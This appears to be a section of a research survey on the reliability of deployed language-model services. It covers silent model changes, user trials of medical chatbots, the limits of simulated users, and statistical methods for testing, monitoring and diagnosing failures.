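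In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They reported that its accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that every number in the test was prime. A model that always answers "prime" would score 100%, and one that always answers "composite" would score zero, although neither can tell primes from composites. They also pointed out that the June version put formatting marks around its code, which made the test count working programs as failures.

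Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers to the test and still found that accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. They attributed part of the drop to the fact that the June version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. The revised result is consistent with a model that has kept an ability but no longer uses it under the same prompt, in which case a new prompt may restore performance. Whether the model lost the ability or stopped using it matters less to an operator whose software breaks on the new formatting marks.

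The study is also weak evidence of hidden drift. As Chauvin and colleagues note, it compared versions that OpenAI had openly labelled as different.

### How common undisclosed changes are

Postmortems can't show how often services change or fail. A company usually writes one after enough users complain, and it decides whether to publish, so the public record leaves out faults that nobody noticed or that companies fixed quietly. Explaining failures in detail may also make a company look less reliable than one that publishes nothing.

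Monitoring from outside can fill part of this gap. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints at ten companies, and recorded the log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) of the most likely first tokens in the reply. They averaged these over 24 requests, then over the next 24, and calculated

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two averages for token i, and n is the number of tokens. An S of 1 means that the tokens' probabilities typically rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. The researchers counted a change only if S exceeded 1 and was also far above the endpoint's normal variation.

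The researchers found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four involved models with open weights, which users might expect to be more stable. The count probably misses many small changes. It may also include harmless ones, since in at least one case the text of the tokens changed but the probabilities did not. The method can't distinguish new weights from new software, or measure whether answers got better or worse.

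The researchers found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but they observed them for a combined 6.9 years, which is too short to rule out occasional changes. If changes occur independently at a constant rate, a rate of up to about 0.43 per endpoint per year would be consistent with seeing none. The sample is also selective, because only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned the probabilities that the method needs.

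When Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

A later method needs only the text of the reply. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature of zero, the model sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change in the model can make it return the same one every time. Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. This is nearly three times the earlier rate, but the endpoints and the test were different, and 23 days is a short period.

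Public records confirmed the cause of only one of the eight. On January 29, 2026, Together AI's changelog recorded that requests for Mistral 7B would now go to Ministral 3 14B, a different model, so a program that still requested Mistral 7B by name received answers from the new model.

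## Trials with users and surveys of developers

In most tests of language models, a researcher or a program writes the input. In ordinary use, people decide what to tell the model and which parts of its answer to follow, so a service can fail even when the model could have answered correctly. Randomized trials can measure how using a model affects people's results. They assign people to groups by chance, so a clear difference between the groups probably comes from the tools each group received. Surveys of developers record how they build services and what they find difficult, but cannot show that the developers' methods work.

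### A medical trial with members of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Medicine*) reports a trial that asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves as patients in up to two of ten written scenarios. Participants chose a level of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

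One group used GPT-4o, another used Llama 3, and a third used Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| Model | Right level of care, model alone | Relevant condition named, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in conversation with a participant |
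|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies a rate somewhat below 50%. Participants chose the right level of care in about 43% of responses, and no group that used a model differed significantly from the control group. Random guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

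The trial is good evidence that using these chatbots instead of their usual sources made people worse at naming conditions. The groups chose the right level of care about equally often, so the trial doesn't show that the chatbots led people to worse care.

### Where the information was lost

The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they read the whole scenario, but in about 69% when a participant described it. Missing information probably explains much of this drop. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In 7 of these, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the range of useful answers.

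Participants lost more information when they wrote their final answers. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. A response counted as correct if it contained at least one relevant condition, so listing fewer conditions also gave participants fewer chances to be correct.

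The models also made mistakes. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Experiments on prompt wording have found similar instability in individual answers.

The models' scores on exam questions did little to predict these problems. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the conditions in the scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

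*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that medical tests of language models usually begin after someone has turned a patient's account into a clear clinical problem. Doctors do much of this work by asking questions. The paper cites a classic study in which the diagnosis made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients.

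### Why simulated users were poor substitutes

Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. They told it that it had no medical knowledge, must not invent symptoms and should use everyday language. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, well above the results for real people.

A simulation that overestimates success could still be useful if it identified the scenarios that people find hardest. To check this, the study fitted straight lines to predict real participants' scores on each scenario from simulated patients' scores. For the level of care, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33, so if simulated patients scored 30 points higher on one scenario than on another, real participants would be expected to score only about 6 to 10 points higher. For naming conditions, the slopes were between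 −0.17 and −0.01, which indicates no relationship. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model.

One likely reason for the poor predictions is that the simulated patients varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care in all ten runs or in none. Running GPT-4o ten times is more like asking one person ten times than asking ten different people. GPT-4o also keeps its medical knowledge when told that it has none, so it may have been better than real people at deciding which symptoms to mention and which suggestions to accept.

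Outside medicine, simulated users also differ from real ones. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated users gave chatbots more positive feedback and caused fewer difficulties in conversation, which could make the chatbots look better than they are. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. The simulated customers made agents look worse than they were on difficult tasks and better on moderately difficult ones, so an evaluator can't correct the results by subtracting a fixed number of points.

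This is a reason to be cautious about the failure rates in other experiments with simulated users, including those on split instructions and τ-bench's airline tasks. Comparisons between two conditions are probably safer when both use the same simulated user, though that user may still suit one model better than another.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) used 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and writing documents. When its simulated users had profiles describing a real person's background and writing style, their ratings of assistants correlated at about 0.7 with human judgements. This suggests that such simulations can help to rank assistants, but not that they give accurate failure rates, because a simulator that added 20 points to every assistant's score would still rank them perfectly.

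### Trials with newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, before reasoning models were in wide use. Their participants read about symptoms rather than experiencing them. Real patients might describe their symptoms more fully, or fear might make them less careful. The scenarios covered common conditions, and the results could differ for rare ones.

Two later trials by Google address some of these limits, because their participants asked about their own health. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five ways of prompting Gemini. In the basic version, the user led the conversation. The other four versions made the model gather more information before giving its final list of possible diagnoses, and on average they were 27.6% more accurate than the basic one. Versions with standard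 medical questions included the right diagnosis among their top five 77.5% of the time, compared with 72.1% for those that chose their own questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This result supports the view that chatbots fail partly because users leave out important facts, and shows that an operator can reduce the problem with a better prompt. The researchers measured the accuracy of the model's list, so the result doesn't show that users then make better decisions. They also relied on participants' own reports of diagnoses from a healthcare provider, and only 1,228 people, about 9% of the total, reported one.

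Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, tested chatbots that help people prepare for a medical appointment. All of them ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and differed only in their system prompts. The control chatbot had brief instructions to answer health questions and keep a summary for the visit. The others also had to collect background information, explain what to expect and suggest questions for the clinician. The table shows the percentage of conversations that received a positive rating:

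| Measure | Control prompt | Structured prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: preparation was comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Clinicians: content fitted the patient's situation | 90.4% | 98.9% |
| Patients: felt prepared | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Patients: confident about what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |
| Patients: satisfied with the tool | 62.0% | 74.0% |

Patients' and clinicians' ratings were not significantly correlated, so a user's satisfaction is weak evidence that an answer is good. The clinicians' ratings may also be biased towards the structured prompts, because the clinicians rated how the model handled the same steps specified in those prompts.

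Many participants dropped out or were excluded after random assignment, which weakens the comparison. The main analysis included only 802 of the 5,960 people assigned to a chatbot. It covered 42% of those who started using the control chatbot and 50% of those who started using the structured ones, so the remaining groups may have differed in ways that affected the results.

Neither Google trial included a group without AI, so the trials can't confirm or contradict the finding that people did no better with a chatbot than with their usual sources.

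Newer models still often fail to ask for information they need. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on cases reconstructed from medical conversations and similar sources. With a short prompt about the task, the models asked for more information in only 33.5% of the cases where that was the right next step. They often recommended a form of care instead. Google's more detailed interview prompts may work better, but the two studies used different models and measures.

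People with medical training may benefit more from a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked on written cases. Those with a language model chose the correct main diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The students probably knew better than the general public which facts to provide and how to judge the model's suggestions. But the cases were also different, and in one case no student in the control group found the right diagnosis, so there was more room for a model to help. Medical training doesn't guarantee a large gain. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which physicians with a model did only slightly better than those without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

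Huazhong University of Science and Technology registered a larger trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, that could test the result for the general public more directly. The trial compared AI assistance with ordinary internet search among 6,360 participants. It ended in July 2025, but its results do not seem to be public yet.

### How developers build agents

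In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied how developers make agents reliable enough to use. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners. The main survey results cover the 86 systems in production or pilot use. Many questions had far fewer answers because participants could skip them.

Of the 20 teams interviewed, 14 used existing models without changing the weights and relied on prompts to control them. Five fine-tuned models on examples, in some cases only for certain clients, and one used models trained with reinforcement learning. Teams said changing the weights took a lot of work, which they might have to repeat for each new version of the model.

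Prompts and other software written for one model also sometimes stopped working well when a new version replaced it, so some teams kept the old version running alongside the new one. A model that is better on average can therefore make a particular system less reliable.

Most developers also limited how many steps an agent could take on its own. Of the 60 systems for which the survey had an answer, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. A low limit is a sensible precaution because errors can compound over a long task. Some teams also let agents read data but not change it, or tested the agents' changes in an isolated environment first.

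The survey can't show how much these limits improved reliability, because it covered systems that had reached users or a pilot, without a comparison group of abandoned projects. If 68% of abandoned agents also stopped within ten steps, the limit would be equally common among successes and failures. A trial could test the limit's effect by randomly assigning similar tasks to agents with different limits. The figures also describe practice in 2025, and developers may since have let more capable models take more steps.

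Of 31 systems, 74% used human reviewers to check their output, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. Many combined these methods. Human review helps only if the reviewer can recognise a mistake, and participants in the medical trial often could not. It may work better in the systems that Pan and colleagues describe, where the reviewers were often specialists such as nurses or software engineers.

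Pan and colleagues call reliability the top challenge in developing agents. Their interviews suggest it was a major concern, but their survey is weak evidence that it ranked first. Only 29 respondents ranked the challenges, and 11 of them (37.9%) put "Core Technical Performance" first. With so few people, even a random sample would be compatible with a true share of roughly 23% to 56%. The category also included speed, scalability and limits on computing resources, so some of the 11 may have been thinking mainly of those.

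The sample was also not random, because the researchers recruited people through their professional networks and through events and courses on AI agents, many of them connected with the University of California, Berkeley. They advise readers to treat the results as qualitative evidence about how practitioners work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

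## How to test for reliability and maintain it in use

A benchmark score is the share of test questions a model answered correctly under one set of conditions. It does not show how often a particular service will fail, because it does not account for which requests that service's users send. It also leaves out how much harm each failure does. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), addressed to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), objects that ordinary accuracy counts a result in the wrong format and a deleted production database as equal failures.

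NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes two meanings of a benchmark score, which are accuracy on the benchmark's own questions and accuracy on all similar questions. The second is more uncertain because the benchmark contains only a sample of those questions. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the benchmark but not on the wider set. Neither figure indicates how accurate a model will be for a company's customers unless their requests resemble the benchmark questions.

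### Looking for faults and estimating failures

Zhao separates tests that look for faults from tests that estimate how often a service will fail in use. Engineers look for faults by choosing hard or suspicious cases, but to estimate the failure rate they need cases in the proportions that users will send.

Confusing the two can produce very wrong failure rates. Suppose disputes about foreign currency make up 2% of a company's billing conversations, but a tester draws half the test from them. If the service fails in 10% of these conversations and 1% of the others, the test shows a failure rate of 5.5%. Customers experience a rate of

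0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.2%

A tester who knows how common each kind of request is can make this correction and use the same test for both purposes. But weighting the results can't show how the model performs on kinds of requests that the test left out.

### A worked example

The billing-support claim that Zhao uses as an example has five parts:

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Users | The company's customers, with the mix of billing disputes they actually bring |
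| Unit | One conversation, from a new dispute until an answer, escalation to a person, abandonment or a length limit |
| Failure | Materially wrong billing advice, disclosure of private account data, or a false report that the dispute is resolved |
| Version | One fixed combination of model, system prompt, sampling settings, retrieval, filters, permissions and routing |
| Bound | A 95% upper confidence bound below 2.5% |

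The last row requires the upper bound on the failure rate, as well as the estimate, to be below the limit. In Zhao's illustration, the estimate is 1.8% but the upper bound is 2.9%, which exceeds the 2.5% limit. The company should not accept the service on this evidence, although the true rate may still be below 2.5%.

Suppose a tester samples n independent conversations and finds no serious failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes the chance 5%:

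p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 118 conversations the bound is 2.51%, and with 119 it is 2.49%, so 119 is the smallest number that meets the requirement.

A good service can easily fail such a short test. If its true failure rate is 1%, it has only about a 30% chance of completing 119 conversations without a serious failure. A longer test can allow a few failures and still support the same bound:

| Serious failures allowed | Conversations needed | Chance that a service with a 1% failure rate passes |
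|---|---|---|
| 0 | 119 | 30% |
| 1 | 188 | 44% |
| 2 | 250 | 54% |

The tester must choose a row before testing starts. Someone who plans for 119 conversations, sees one failure and then continues to 188 gives the service a second chance to pass, so the confidence falls below 95%.

These numbers are also correct only if the judge makes no errors. If the judge misses 20% of serious failures, a true rate of 2.5% will appear to be 2.0%, and the tester needs 149 conversations without a detected failure. Zhao recommends having experts check a sample of the judgements to measure such errors.

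### When conversations are not independent

Conversations with the same customer may concern the same account or the same unusual problem, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If each customer contributes m conversations and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, the required number grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With five conversations per customer and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so the test needs about 215 conversations (119 × 1.8) from 43 customers. If the correlation were 1, more conversations with the same customer would add no information, and the test would need 119 customers.

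The factor is designed for averages and is only a rough guide when failures are rare. If customers' failure rates follow a beta distribution, a common assumption, 170 conversations would be enough. The tester cannot estimate the correlation from a test without failures, so they have to use earlier data or make a cautious assumption.

The same problem affects benchmarks that ask several questions about one passage. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applied a correction for this grouping, taken from the social sciences, to results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so ignoring the grouping would have made the score seem three times as precise as it was.

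### How to design and report a test

The best source of test cases is a random sample of real requests, plus extra examples of rare but serious ones. Records of use are often incomplete, and privacy rules may limit access to them. Benchmark questions and simulated users can fill gaps, but tests with simulated patients and customers have been poor predictors of how often models fail with real people.

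Tests should also include each request in several of the forms that users give it. Zhao notes the need to check that a new wording keeps the same task and to measure how often users write that way. A test with typos in half the words can expose a weakness, but it gives little information about the failure rate if users rarely write like that. The analysis should group different wordings of one request together, for the same reason that it groups conversations with one customer.

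Repeated runs show whether a model fails on the same requests every time, which is why Princeton's researchers recommend them. Repetition also makes the average more precise, but only up to a point. If n questions each receive K answers, the variance of the average score is

(variance between questions + average variance between answers to the same question / K) / n

In Miller's example, where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1, getting two answers to each question instead of one reduces the variance of the average score by a third. Four answers reduce it by half, and the reduction can never exceed two-thirds. A tester who has a fixed number of answers to collect and only wants a precise average should therefore use more questions rather than more repeats. Lowering the temperature to reduce noise is a mistake unless the service will run at that temperature.

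For a score s on n independent questions marked right or wrong, the standard error is

√(s × (1 − s) / n)

and the 95% interval is about 1.96 standard errors on either side. This formula fails for very rare errors. After 119 conversations without a failure it gives an interval of zero width, whereas the exact method gives an upper bound of 2.49%.

Comparing two models, prompts or hosts question by question gives a more precise result than treating their scores as separate samples. Suppose two models score 80% and 83% on the same 1,000 questions. If their scores are treated as separate samples, the 3-point difference has a margin of error of about 3.4 points, so it could be due to chance. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5 across questions, the margin for the paired difference is about 2.4 points, so the 3-point difference is evidence of a real one. Miller estimates that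 a test needs about 1,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, under favourable assumptions. In another of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions can reliably detect a difference only if it is at least 13.2 points with one answer per question, or 7.5 points with ten.

Mistakes in the answer key can distort some measures more than others. According to Princeton University's comment, an agent that confidently completes a task but is marked wrong because of an error in the answer key will look overconfident. When the researchers removed tasks with known grading errors, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

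Official guidance now covers much of this method. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft for public comment on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published that July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public bodies, builds on that draft. It recommends recording the model version, provider, prompt templates, sampling settings, reasoning effort and evaluation code, along with full logs of inputs and outputs. Tests of agents should also record the harness.

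The network's guidance also warns against using the same questions to choose a prompt and to report its score. Suppose someone tries 20 prompts, each on a different set of 100 questions, and every prompt has an 80% chance of producing a right answer. The best of them will typically score about 87% by luck. As a rule of thumb, the guidance suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and keeping the rest for the final test.

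These documents mostly concern general benchmarks. In August 2026, NIST released another draft that is closer to what an operator needs. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations.

### Keeping a service reliable after release

An operator should request a specific, dated version of a model where the provider offers one, because the model behind a name can change. One host, for example, began answering requests for Mistral 7B with a different model. Even with a dated version, the serving software may change, and providers eventually withdraw old versions.

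Anthropic found that word limits in Claude Code's system prompt were causing harm when it removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations than it had used before release. This supports testing each line of a system prompt, though the broader evaluations may partly explain the finding. The method also takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 questions per version, testing a ten-line prompt and the ten versions with one line removed requires 11,000 answers. The method can also miss two lines that cause problems only in combination.

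**Gradual release.** *Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem* (2026), ice-ice-bear's commentary on the Claude Code faults, compares them to classic failures in ordinary online services. Engineers who run such services often release a change to a small share of users first. If a service handles 100,000 conversations a day and a change raises the failure rate from 2% to 3%, a full release causes about 1,000 extra failures a day, while a release to 1% of users causes about 10.

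Gradual release limits the damage from a fault but doesn't necessarily reveal it. Anthropic and OpenAI both tried faulty changes on small groups without recognising the problem. An operator would need to judge about 1,750 conversations with the new version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 2% to 3%, even if the old rate were known exactly. At 1,000 conversations a day, that takes almost two days. Assigning users at random makes the comparison fairer, and keeping each user on one version prevents the two versions from mixing in a conversation.

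**Continuous tests in production.** After its server bugs in 2025, Anthropic said it would continuously run quality evaluations on the systems that serve users, and would make those evaluations better at telling working software from broken software. Such tests should use the same route as users' requests. The operator also needs to allow for false alarms, since a daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate will raise about 18 a year.

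Tests with known answers can't detect every change in real use. Pan and colleagues, in their work on reliability engineering, also recommend tracking changes in users' inputs, how often the system declines to answer, and how often people override it. These signals are easy to collect, but a rise in overrides may mean only that reviewers have become stricter.

**Triggers for retesting.** Pan and colleagues advise retesting whatever a changed prompt, model, tool or workflow affects. Zhao adds changes in users and in the method of judging failures, as well as a fixed review date. What the operator must repeat depends on the change:

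| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model, prompt, settings, retrieval, tools or host | Run the service again on every kind of request the change could affect |
| The mix of requests | Reweight the old results and test any new kinds of request |
| The definition of failure, or the judge | Score the stored conversations again |

Full logs save money as well as helping with diagnosis, because an operator who kept only the average score would have to repeat the whole test in all three cases.

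### What testing costs and what it cannot cover

Human review is often the main expense. At ten minutes per conversation, judging 215 conversations takes about 36 hours. A model can do most of the judging more cheaply, but people still have to check a sample. The network's guidance suggests starting with a small trial to catch bugs before paying for the full run, but it does not specify which practices an evaluator with little money should prioritize.

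Most services don't need to test every combination of conditions. Nine conditions with three settings each give 19,683 combinations, and testing each with 119 conversations would take more than 2.3 million conversations. An operator can instead fix many of the conditions, such as the system prompt and the temperature, and sample the others as they occur in use. If the 119 conversations are a random sample of use, they are enough to bound the overall failure rate, however many different requests are possible.

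An operator can vary several conditions at once to learn which ones cause failures. Pan and colleagues recommend experimental designs that spread a limited number of tests across the possible combinations. For nine conditions with three settings each, 27 well-chosen combinations can include every pair of settings for any two conditions. They also suggest deliberately adding tool faults, corrupted inputs or heavier use, because this reveals weaknesses sooner than waiting for such problems to occur. These stress tests help engineers find faults but don't directly give a failure rate.

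The objection is much stronger for rare disasters. Showing that a failure occurs in fewer than one conversation in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent conversations with no failures. Sampling also cannot put a limit on how often deliberate attacks will succeed, because, as Zhao points out, attackers can change their inputs in response to the defences. In these cases an operator should limit the damage a failure can do, for example by denying an agent permission to delete files or by requiring a person to approve large payments.

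### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy for a failure depends on which change makes it disappear. To find that change, an operator can take the failed request from the logs, restore its full context, and run it several times unchanged, then change one condition at a time and run it again. The unchanged runs are essential because they show how often the request fails without any change. If it fails only half the time, a single run after a useless change will still succeed about half the time, and the change will seem to have worked.

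| What the operator finds | Likely source of the failure | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| The request succeeds on a reference installation of the same weights | Serving stack | Correct the settings or change host |
| It succeeds when the context contains the right document | Retrieval | Improve the search or update the documents |
| It succeeds as one complete message in a new conversation | Earlier conversation | Gather the user's requirements and start again |
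| It succeeds in most unchanged runs | Random variation | Take a vote, or check the answer before acting on it |
| The model answers correctly but the user receives nothing | Safety layer | Adjust the filter |
| It fails under every reasonable condition, but another model succeeds | Weights | Change model, or retrain |

NIST's statistical work shows why the average score is not enough for this diagnosis. The tested models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and the other about formal logic. On the table problems, results varied more between questions but less between runs of the same question. On the logic problems, a model was more likely to get the same question right in one run and wrong in another. Voting is therefore more promising for the logic problems, while the table problems call for examining the questions that models get wrong.

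A check is most useful when the operator can't prevent a failure but can easily recognise it. For example, a program can catch an invented account by looking it up, whether the error comes from the weights or the context, but judging whether advice is sensible usually takes a qualified person.

Diagnosing a random sample of failures also shows how much each remedy could achieve. Suppose that of 100 failures, 50 disappear with the right document, 20 disappear in most repeated runs, and 30 persist under every reasonable condition. Better retrieval could then prevent at most half. Retraining might be worth its cost if the 30 persistent failures are the most harmful, but it would be a poor first step if most of them are minor.

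Changing an inference-time condition is usually cheaper and easier to reverse than retraining. Some failures require different weights, though, and training on varied wordings or on requests split across several turns has made models less sensitive to these differences. After any remedy, the operator should test the service on new cases, because a remedy that fixes the failures used for diagnosis may not fix others. Retraining requires the broadest testing because new weights can change the answer to any request.
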